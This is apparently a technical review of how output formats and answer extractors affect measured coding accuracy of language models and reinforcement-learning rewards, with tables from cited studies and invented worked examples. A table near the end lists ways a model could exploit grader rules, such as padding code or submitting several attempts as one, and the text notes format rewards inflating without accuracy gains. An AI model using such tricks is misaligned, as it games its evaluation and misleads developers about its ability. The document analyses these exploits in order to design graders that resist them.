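| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
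| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

The first six models have open weights, and all of them did worse when asked for a format. Their average accuracy was 61.5% with free answers and 57.3% with a format requested. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid responses from 56% to 92%, but accuracy fell slightly further, to 55.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for a format, and better decoding software could recover only a small part of it.

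Three of the four commercial models did no worse when they were only asked for a format, but enforcing one could still lower scores sharply. On MATH-500, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points when the software forced it to write XML, because it filled the answer slot with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

A rule-based scorer would have overstated these losses. The average loss on MATH-500 was 10.1 points with that scorer and 6.6 points when a language model judged the same answers. So about a third of the apparent loss came from correct answers that the scorer failed to parse.

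The rest seems to come from how the models write when a format is required. Of the formatted responses, 71% were shorter than the free ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the format changed the length most, whether it made the response longer or shorter. About a quarter of all right answers turned wrong under a format request, but that figure is hard to interpret because the researchers sampled each answer only once, with some randomness, so two free answers to the same question would sometimes disagree too.

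Letting the model answer freely, then asking it in a second request to put its answer into the format, recovered most of the loss. This significantly improved accuracy over the one-step version in 42 of 72 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly reduced it in two. Letting the model reason privately before writing the formatted answer improved accuracy about as often (43 of 72) but reduced it in 11 cases.

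The two-step scores were often higher than the free-answer scores, which reformatting alone can't explain. The second request repeats the problem, so the model probably gets another chance to solve it, and the comparison somewhat overstates how much separating the steps helps.

### JSON and XML around code

Putting a program inside JSON creates a problem that a mathematical answer seldom has. A JSON string can't contain a real line break, so the model has to write each one as a backslash followed by an n. Some models add a second backslash. Here are two made-up responses, each with the `largest` function from earlier:

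```text
{"solution": "def largest(xs):\n    return max(xs)"}
{"solution": "def largest(xs):\\n    return max(xs)"}
```

When a model puts a two-line function in a JSON string, it should write the line break as `\n`, which a JSON parser turns into a real line break. If the model writes `\\n` instead, the parser returns one line with a literal backslash and n in the middle, which isn't valid Python. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports that this fault pushed HumanEval+ pass rates close to zero until the paper's extractor corrected it. Without the correction, the scores would have looked like a collapse in programming ability.

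With the correction in place, requiring JSON only slightly reduced the percentage of problems solved. The study had five OpenAI models write code in free form, in JSON or in XML tags. It combined each format with three personas and three levels of urgency, for 27 prompts per problem. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved under each format.

| Model | Free form | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
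| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 75.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 89.1 |

Requiring JSON lowered the GPT-4o models' scores by about 2.6 points and made almost no difference to the GPT-4.1 models. XML tags raised the GPT-4o models' scores by 2 to 4 points. The models are old and the problems short and easy, so the effect may be different on harder work.

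The study's figures don't really support its headline result, that several requests together do far more harm than each one alone. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, 79.3% with JSON alone and 82.9% with extreme urgency alone. With JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency together, it solved 73.2%, while adding up the separate gains predicted 85.4%. The researchers describe this 12.2-point shortfall as about 20 more failed problems, but the model failed only one more problem than it did with the plain prompt.

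The fifth model, o3-mini, scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and about 88% on average with either JSON or XML. The researchers suggest that a fixed format complements its hidden reasoning. A failure to extract its answers under the plain prompt seems at least as likely, since the model scored 77% or more with every other prompt, including those that added only a persona or an urgent tone.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on an open coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, also describes the burden of escaping many lines of code in JSON. The team introduced an XML-style format for tool calls that lets the model write long pieces of code without nested quotation marks.

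### Ways to write an edit

A coding agent rarely answers with a complete program. It works inside a harness, the software that shows the model files, runs its commands and returns the results. The model acts through tool calls, structured messages that name a tool and its inputs, and many of these calls edit a file. There are three common edit formats:

- In whole-file editing, the model writes out the complete new file. There is nothing to match, but a one-line change to a long file uses many tokens and gives the model a chance to alter other lines by mistake.
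- In a search/replace block, the model quotes the old lines and then gives the new ones. The edit fails if the quotation differs from the file by even a space, or if the same lines appear twice.
- In a unified diff, the format used by the version-control program Git, the model marks removed and added lines and includes line numbers and some unchanged lines around them.

The best-known comparisons come from the developers of the coding assistant Aider, who have tested edit formats on many models. According to *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), they found that diff-style formats save tokens but produce more edits that the software can't apply, especially with weaker models.

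Later results are more mixed. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) ran two DeepSeek models on Aider's benchmark and found that whole-file and search/replace editing performed about equally well. Unified diffs used more tokens than whole files because they repeat the old code next to the new. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found that the best format depends on the model's size and on whether it is applying a change or writing one.

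Unified diffs are easier than search/replace blocks for a program to apply correctly but harder for a model to write. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) isolated the failures that don't come from the model by converting known-correct edits into each format and applying them by program. Unified diffs always produced the right file, but search/replace blocks did so only 81% to 94% of the time. In all 11 failures, the search text matched more than one place. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) had models write the edits and found that a format in the style of unified diffs lowered accuracy significantly, apparently because the unchanged lines confused the models. Search/replace was about as accurate as rewriting the affected block, though it can break if the code contains the delimiters.

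An agent can usually try again after a failed edit, since the harness returns an error message. A clumsy format may therefore raise the bill more than it lowers the score. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave an agent a tool that edits named parts of a program, such as a function. Without it, the agent had to replace exact strings of text, which with GPT-5-mini lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points but raised the cost by 38.7%.

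The format also matters when it is part of the training data. In *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, a model trained to edit Flutter apps (written in the Dart language) step by step did much worse than one trained to write the result directly, and was competitive only on short, local changes. *SWE-Edit* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to choose between find-and-replace and a whole-file rewrite for each edit. Its reward compares the edited file with the correct one after removing comments and standardising whitespace, so differences in layout don't lower the reward.

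### The same model with two kinds of tool call

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* compares tool-call formats by testing several models with XML and JSON versions of one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | XML | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
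| Kimi K2.5 | 38.8 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.8 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 34.2 | 36.2 |

GLM-4.7 beats Kimi K2.5 by 6 points with XML and loses to it by 12 with JSON. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance, but Kimi's 10-point change is about nine tasks. The two Claude models' scores hardly changed.

Changing the rest of the harness can matter as much. In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked software issues. Before further training, the model solved 44.2% of them with a simple harness and 52.0% with one that an automated search had improved. Reinforcement learning with the simple harness raised its score to 49.8%, so the better harness helped more than the training did. The search could change prompts and feedback as well as the parsing of tool calls, so the gain can't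 be attributed to the format alone.

### Paying an agent for well-formed actions

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used one of the simplest rewards for edits. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on issues from GitHub, showing it the relevant files and asking for search/replace edits. The reward was

R = −1 if the format is wrong, and otherwise the similarity between the model's patch and the developers' patch, from 0 to 1

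The similarity score compares text, and no tests run during training. A badly formatted edit scores a full point below a well-formatted but useless one, a gap at least as large as the one between the worst and best well-formatted edits.

Their results are among the clearest signs that format can account for much of a measured gain in coding. The table shows how the models did on SWE-bench Verified when they were given the right files and asked for one edit. The last column is the second divided by the first.

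| Model | Correct format | Issues fixed | Fixed, among correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| The same, voting over 20 samples | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 29 points. But the untrained model formatted only one edit in eight correctly, and those edits fixed the issue slightly more often than the trained model's did, probably because they were for easier issues. The trained model's 5-point lead over the supervised model, which followed the format equally well, is a fairer estimate of how much reinforcement learning improved the repairs. Nobody has rescored the untrained model's badly formatted edits, so we don't know how many contained a good fix.

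Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for exactly matching the developers' patch and 0 otherwise, keeping the −1 format penalty. The model almost never matched the patch exactly, so its average reward ended near zero and it could learn from little besides the format penalty. It learned the format about as well as it had with the similarity score but was worse at fixing issues. They didn't report a run without the penalty, so the experiment tests the similarity score, not the format rule.

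Supervised training may be enough to teach the format, in which case a similarity reward is useful only if it teaches something more. *Satori-SWE* (2025) found that, starting from a supervised model, a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. A learned reward model improved performance but led to more syntax errors.

Other developers have set the price of a malformed action quite differently:

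- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives −1 if a patch can't be parsed, 0 if it leaves the code unchanged, and otherwise a similarity score. The zero keeps a model from earning credit for a well-formed edit that does nothing.
- *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) subtracts 0.5 for an editing command with the wrong syntax.
- *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives nothing for a tool call with invalid JSON or any extra text, and 0.125 for valid JSON. The researchers cut the payment for valid JSON to this size once the model produced it reliably. Correct arguments earn up to 0.5.
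- *GLM-4.5* (2025) pays for a tool call only if the format and the content are both right.
- *T²PO* (2026) reads a malformed action with a more lenient parser and still carries it out, but subtracts a fixed penalty from the final reward.

The last rule suits agents. Under a format gate, one missing tag can end a long run and waste everything the model did correctly. If the harness carries out the action anyway, the run continues and the reward still favors the correct format.

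The Qwen3-Coder-Next developers target the penalty more precisely. The reward for a whole run depends on the final result, but a program also checks every tool call and penalizes the tokens of invalid ones. With only a reward for the final result, training would strengthen every action in a successful run, including the mistakes. The added penalty lets a run that fixes the bug after one malformed call earn credit for the fix without reinforcing the bad call. The developers don't report a comparison without the penalty, but they found it particularly effective to remove examples with malformed calls from the training data.

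*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) penalises faults that a single response can't have: tool calls with missing or wrong parameters, calls placed inside the model's reasoning where the harness won't find them, repeated calls to the same tool in one turn, and too many calls at once.

### Moving to another tool's format

An agent may have to work in a harness that it never saw in training. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on successful runs by a larger model to test how well skills carry over to a new harness. One benchmark covered general tool use, not coding. The model had to call the right functions over several turns, and the harnesses differed mainly in how it had to write the calls. The table shows success rates, averaged over four training runs.

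| Trained on | Native calls | JSON | Python-style calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6 | 33.5 | 28.2 |
| Native calls only | 53.8 | 0.1 | 14.2 |
| JSON only | 23.4 | 47.7 | 30.7 |
| Python-style calls only | 31.5 | 33.8 | 47.7 |
| All three | 60.2 | 50.2 | 49.1 |

Training on native calls alone almost eliminated the model's ability to use JSON. It also cut success from 20.6% to 2.5% on an XML format that no version had trained on. The model trained on all three formats beat each model trained on a single format, even in that model's own format, so it was able to use what it learned about the tasks in one format when working in another.

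The researchers then showed that the model had kept the skill it learned from the other formats but couldn't express it in native calls. They gave it practice runs whose instructions spelled out exactly which calls to make, so it had to write the calls but not work out the solution. Training on tasks in the other formats lowered its success with native calls from 44.6% to 8.5%. Success was 32.5% with the practice runs alone and 58.8% with both.

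Reinforcement learning did much less damage. Lee and colleagues used GRPO to train the same starting model in one harness on a benchmark of medical-record tasks. Its success rate in that harness rose from 36.1% to 59.8%, and its scores in three other harnesses held steady or rose. SWE-RL reports a similar result for Llama, which got better at ending its mathematics with the requested "Answer:" line after reinforcement learning on search/replace edits. Its MATH score rose from 63.2% to 73.7% under a strict extractor that required the line, and from 70.9% to 73.7% under a lenient one. Supervised training on the same issues, mixed with other data, lowered the strict score to 54.0% and left the lenient one almost unchanged.

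These results seem to conflict with the damage that boxed training did in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Their model already preferred boxes, and the tasks, models and versions of GRPO also differ, so it is too early to call reinforcement learning safe in this respect.

There is less evidence on transfer for coding agents. The Qwen team found that training on runs from one harness helped mostly in that harness. Training on runs from OpenHands, which is highly specialised for software tasks, transferred poorly to SWE-agent, but training on SWE-agent runs transferred moderately well to OpenHands. In *Harness-S* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model still beat models trained with rival methods when run in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower in both than in its training harness.

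Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on runs from four harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, the versions gained an average of 0.48 and 0.77 points in those harnesses. In a harness not used in training, the first lost 0.03 points and the second gained 0.13. Scores differed far more between harnesses, averaging 2.14% in Aider and 9.27% in OpenHands. The gains were too small to show whether training transferred to other harnesses.

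Variety in the training formats seems to help. With the amount of data held constant, the Qwen team found that the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of tool-call templates in its training. They also tested whether models could write correctly formatted calls for five coding tools. Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 92.7%, close to the top average of 93.7% from DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 averaged 49.3%, and its scores ranged from 14% to 84% depending on the tool. The test may favour Qwen, because the team designed it while improving its own model's formatting. But GLM-4.7 got every call right for one tool and none for another, so it clearly hasn't learned a general skill of following whatever format the prompt describes.

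## How can format and correctness be kept apart in training and testing?

Developers can keep format and correctness apart by measuring them separately from the start and rewarding format only when the program works. No study cited here tested the whole procedure below, but each step has its own evidence. Much of that evidence comes from mathematics, and some steps rest mainly on the arithmetic of GRPO.

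### Check what the extractor finds before training

The starting model should generate about eight responses to each of a hundred problems, and the training extractor should process them all. The figures to record are the extraction rate, the share of programs that pass, and the share of problems for which every response gets the same reward.

Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes two failed runs that such a check would have caught. In one, the task was too hard and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. In the other, on an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every response. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward climbed to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

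Both failures produce a flat reward curve but need different fixes. A low extraction rate suggests a problem with the format or the length limit, while a high one suggests that the coding problems are too hard or the tests are broken. Verma also advises deciding before launch how many steps without reward should end the run.

### Use a format the model already knows

An unfamiliar delimiter can lower a model's score even before training starts. In *R³L* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 73.8% on GSM8K before training with its answers in a box and 66.5% with them in answer tags. For programs, the code fence is usually the safe choice, since chat models tend to use it by default.

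If a tool needs a format that the model rarely writes, a short round of supervised training can teach the model to use it. Verma trained on a few hundred worked solutions for 313 steps, and the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. This share can rise even if the model still writes malformed responses on its own, so Verma recommends also checking the responses it generates.

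This stage should stay short. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the coding problems they also used for reinforcement learning, and its average over several code benchmarks fell from 50.4% to 39.1%. Training on the model's own correct programs, rewritten in the new format, seems safer, since Xin and colleagues found that in mathematics a model's own responses made much better examples than reference solutions. Including a few other formats, each with a prompt that asks for it, should help prevent the kind of fixed habit that Chang and colleagues produced with supervised training.

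### Read the code leniently at first

Early in training, the reward should give credit for a correct program wherever it appears in the response. Otherwise, the update lowers the probability of correct programs that lack a code fence.

For mathematics, Verma recommends the opposite, an extractor that reads one boxed answer and returns nothing if the box is missing. The recommendations differ mostly because a lucky match is far less likely with unit tests than with a single number.

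Lenient extraction should not change the program itself. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar programming libraries, sensibly looks first for Python blocks that parse, then for other blocks that parse, then for an unclosed block or a response with no fence. On MBPP, the extractor in *EpiCaR* (2026) also adds the function's first line if the model left it out. That may be fair in a test of reasoning, but in a reward it would reinforce incomplete code.

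The lenient extractor also needs rechecking during training, because one that extracts code accurately at first can work poorly in the reward when the model's responses change. Once the model follows the format nearly every time, the developer can switch to a strict extractor.

### Pay for format only when the program passes

Verma describes a common failure when training models on mathematics, in which the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. This happens because format is the only reward the model can earn. The suggested fix is to multiply the format reward by correctness instead of adding the two.

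For code, the best evidence on this kind of outcome gate comes from Fan and colleagues, although they gated a reward for reasoning, not for format. Their reward is

R = R_format + R_tests + (R_reasoning if every test passes, otherwise 0)

R_format is 1 if the response uses its reasoning and answer tags correctly, and R_tests is 1 if the program passes every test. R_reasoning is a score from 0 to 1 given by a separate model trained to judge reasoning. If the program fails any test, the response earns nothing for its reasoning, however good it is.

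Fan and colleagues compared this strict gate with two looser rewards over the first 500 training steps, measuring results on LiveCodeBench. One added the reasoning score to the total, and the other multiplied that score by the share of tests passed. Both did worse than the gate, and addition did worst. With addition, the reasoning score came close to 1.0 within 50 steps while benchmark performance stalled. With the gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and stayed moderate. Fan and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

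In the full run of 1,600 steps, the average benchmark score rose from 50.4% to 54.9% with format and test rewards alone, and to 58.5% with the gated reasoning reward added. On HumanEval, format and test rewards alone lowered the score from 88.4% to 85.9%, while adding the gated reasoning reward raised it to 90.9%.

The format point in this recipe isn't gated on correctness, so a wrong program with perfect tags still earns 1 of 3 possible points. The experiment supports gating rewards that a model can inflate, such as the format reward, but the study didn't include a test of a gated format point.

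One way to gate format is

R = correct × (1 + 0.1 × format)

where "correct" and "format" are each 1 or 0 and a lenient extractor finds the program. Suppose a group of eight has one correct program with a fence, one correct program without, and six wrong programs. The fenced correct program gets an advantage of +1.84, the unfenced one +1.62, and every wrong program −0.58, whether or not it has a fence. With a strict extractor the bonus would do nothing, because every correct program it can read already has the format.

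### What the gate costs on hard problems

Under a gated reward, the model learns nothing, not even the format, from a group in which every program fails. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. The share rises to 66% at a 5% solve rate and 92% at 1%.

Verma reports a run like this with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The reward was all-or-nothing, and the model made eight attempts per problem. About 70% of the steps had zero reward, and the model learned nothing from them. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the average reward in the other steps was 0.48.

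The most direct remedy is to start with easier problems and raise the difficulty as the model improves. Drawing extra responses until the rewards differ, as in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, also helps if the model sometimes succeeds. If the format itself is the obstacle, the developer can add a small ungated format reward for a limited time. The developer should then remove it completely, because under standard GRPO, shrinking it does not weaken its effect in groups where every program fails.

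### Plot extraction and test success separately

A single reward curve may not show which skill is improving. In Du and colleagues' short runs, the curve mostly reflected the model learning the format.

A training chart for code should show the strict extraction rate and the pass rate under a lenient extractor. If only the extraction rate rises, the model is learning format. If the extraction rate falls while the pass rate holds steady, the model is following the format less often but can still program. The share of extracted programs that parse is also worth plotting, because correct delimiters can enclose broken content. In *CorrGRPO* (2026), for example, a tool call earns its format reward even if the JSON inside is invalid.

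Verma adds another measure, the share of groups in which all rewards are identical. If the reward stops rising and most groups have identical rewards, the training signal has run out. If rewards still vary within groups and the average reward is high, the model may have reached its limit on those problems.

### Code that contains fences

A code fence works badly as a delimiter when the program itself contains one. This made-up response has a correct function, but its help text includes three backticks:

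````text
```python
HELP = """Example:
```
largest([3, 9, 4])
```
"""

def largest(xs):
    return max(xs)
```
````

An extractor that stops at the next fence gets only the first line of the program, which is a syntax error because its string is unfinished.

Lee and Kang used *LatentMD*, their benchmark of Markdown documents with code examples, to measure how often this kind of collision makes extractors fail. They ran three extractors on 19,128 responses from nine models. The table shows the percentage of responses from which each extractor failed to recover the intended code intact.

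| Fences in the response | Markdown parser | Pattern search | Split at fence lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in plain documents | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Outer fence closes too early | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A fence never closes | 84.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Outer fence no longer than the inner ones | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In 38.0% of the responses, the content met the benchmark's structural checks but the fences were faulty. That figure includes responses to prompts that required the model to wrap its whole response in a fence. When the prompt gave no instruction about wrapping, the figure was still 36.9%.

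These errors are much less common on real requests. On 248 prompts from public chat logs, 16 models made them 1.97% of the time. The rate was 17.5% when a model chose to wrap its whole response and 0.77% when it didn't. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped a slide presentation in a three-backtick fence and used the same fence for a C example inside it, so the Markdown parser recovered about half of the slides.

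Newer models wrap their responses less often, but most still choose the wrong fence when they do. When forced to wrap, six of seven newer models failed at least 96% of the time. The seventh, Claude Sonnet 5, failed 34.7% of the time. It mostly handled inner fences of three backticks but not longer ones.

The difficulty arises because the same characters open and close the block. Python's triple quotes caused similar errors, while all 16 models wrote valid JSON at every depth of nesting, since JSON's opening and closing braces differ. That test did not include programs inside JSON strings, where line breaks cause other errors.

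For ordinary Python functions, a code fence is fine. For tasks that involve Markdown, documentation or prompts, it is safer to put the fenced program inside a pair of distinct tags, as in the prompt that Fan and colleagues used. The extractor can then take everything between the tags and remove only the outermost fence lines.

### Which block should count?

A response may contain several code blocks, and each rule for choosing among them rewards a different habit.

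| Rule | Correct program it can miss | How a model can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| First block | One that follows a usage example or a rejected draft | Guess at once, then write anything afterward |
| Last block | One that comes before a usage example | Leave wrong or contradictory programs above it |
| Longest block that parses | A short solution beside a long test script | Pad the program it wants graded |
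| Exactly one block | Any that comes with a separate example | Stop giving helpful examples |
| Any block that passes | None, if the blocks run separately | Submit several attempts as one |

The last rule is the riskiest because a model that solves a problem 30% of the time would earn the reward 66% of the time by writing three independent programs.

Published graders differ in how they handle responses with more than one candidate answer. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* uses the first code block, *NovelAPIBench* uses the longest block that parses, and Verma's mathematics extractor requires exactly one box. The grader in *Learning When to Think* (2026) rejects a multiple-choice response that names more than one option, which stops a model from hedging between them.

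These studies do not compare the rules as rewards, so the choice has to rest on reasoning about the incentives each rule creates. A reasonable plan is to ask for one code block, accept the last block that defines the required function at first, and require exactly one block in the final answer once the model complies. The strict rule also helps users, because the only program they can copy is the one that passed the tests.

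### Scoring a finished model

A test report should name the extractor, its fallbacks and any repairs it makes. The grader in *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) cuts each response at a stopping point, removes a fence if it finds one, and treats a response with no remaining code as empty. Its reported compile-error rate is therefore measured on the cleaned code, not on the model's original response. Logging which fallback found each program, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, makes the score easier to interpret.

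Evaluations should report each model's extraction rate alongside its score. In multiple-choice tests, Lyu allowed the rates of the two models being compared to differ by up to 20 points. That difference is too large for code, where a loss of a few percent can reverse a close ranking.

The next step is to re-score the stored responses with a second extractor, which removed 82% of the gain in Lyu's main comparison. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this can change a ranking in mathematics. Under a strict extractor, a model trained with three combined rewards scored 58.5% on GSM8K, while a model trained with the best single reward scored 64.9%. When the grader also accepted a number outside the required tags, the combined-reward model scored 67.7% and the single-reward model scored 66.9%.

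A second extractor can also be unfair. Zhang and colleagues justified their rule for removing code fences by counting which models wrote them, not by the scores the rule produced, and confirmed that the rule deleted no code from the original model's programs.

Testing should also include a format that the models' reward did not use. For code, this could be a file with no fence or a block fenced with tildes. *R³L* tested its mathematics models with both boxed and tagged answers. After GRPO training on a different set of problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 16 points on GSM8K with the box and 19 with the tags, so neither format alone explains the loss.

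Finally, the report should give pass@1 and pass@k for some larger k, under both extractors, with at least k samples per problem. If someone asks for pass@10 but supplies only five samples, the evaluation program in the diffusion study computes pass@5, so the result could be mislabeled as pass@10.

### Two invented models on 164 problems

The counts below are invented. Models A and B both write five programs for each of 164 problems, the number in HumanEval. The single-response rows use only the first program. The strict extractor reads code only from a fenced Python block, while the lenient one also finds code elsewhere. In a separate test, the prompt asks for a bare file, which the grader runs without extraction.

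| Problems out of 164 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict extractor finds code | 115 | 162 |
| Passes, strict extractor | 80 | 92 |
| Lenient extractor finds code | 160 | 163 |
| Passes, lenient extractor | 108 | 93 |
| Solved within five attempts, strict | 112 | 104 |
| Solved within five attempts, lenient | 121 | 105 |
| Passes as a bare file | 104 | 24 |

With the strict extractor, B leads A by 56.1% to 48.8%, but B's extraction rate is 98.8% and A's is 70.1%. The lenient extractor finds 28 more correct programs from A and one more from B, which puts A ahead by 65.9% to 56.7%. With five attempts, A also leads under the strict extractor, by 68.3% to 63.4%, because the extractor seldom misses all of A's correct programs for a problem.

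The change from 80 to 108 comes from the same stored responses, so sampling noise cannot explain it. A's lead over B under lenient scoring is less certain, at 15 problems, or about 1.7 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. A better test would count the problems that only one of the two models solves.

The bare-file test shows that B is the less flexible model. It passes 93 problems when the lenient extractor can remove its fences, but only 24 when B has to leave them out.

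### Users need the format too

A correct program in the wrong place is still a failure for a user whose coding tool reads only fenced blocks. That user gets 80 working programs from A and 92 from B, so B is the better choice. Lenient scores alone would not show this.

The solution is to report programming ability and delivery separately. Delivery here means the share of a model's correct programs that arrive in the requested format. As long as the lenient extractor accepts every program the strict one accepts, the two multiply to give the strict score:

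strict score = lenient pass rate × delivery rate

- Model A: 65.9% × 74.1% = 48.8%
- Model B: 56.7% × 98.9% = 56.1%

Lee and Kang separate content from fences in much the same way. In their main test, 66.4% of responses had acceptable content, but 57.2% of those had faulty fences, so about 43% of the acceptable responses were delivered correctly.

Delivery depends on the format requested, so a report should give it for each format that users are likely to need. The two figures also help show what to fix in each model. A's developer can recover up to 28 problems by training the model to use the fence or by adopting a better extractor, while B's developer would gain almost nothing from either and would need to improve the programs the model writes.
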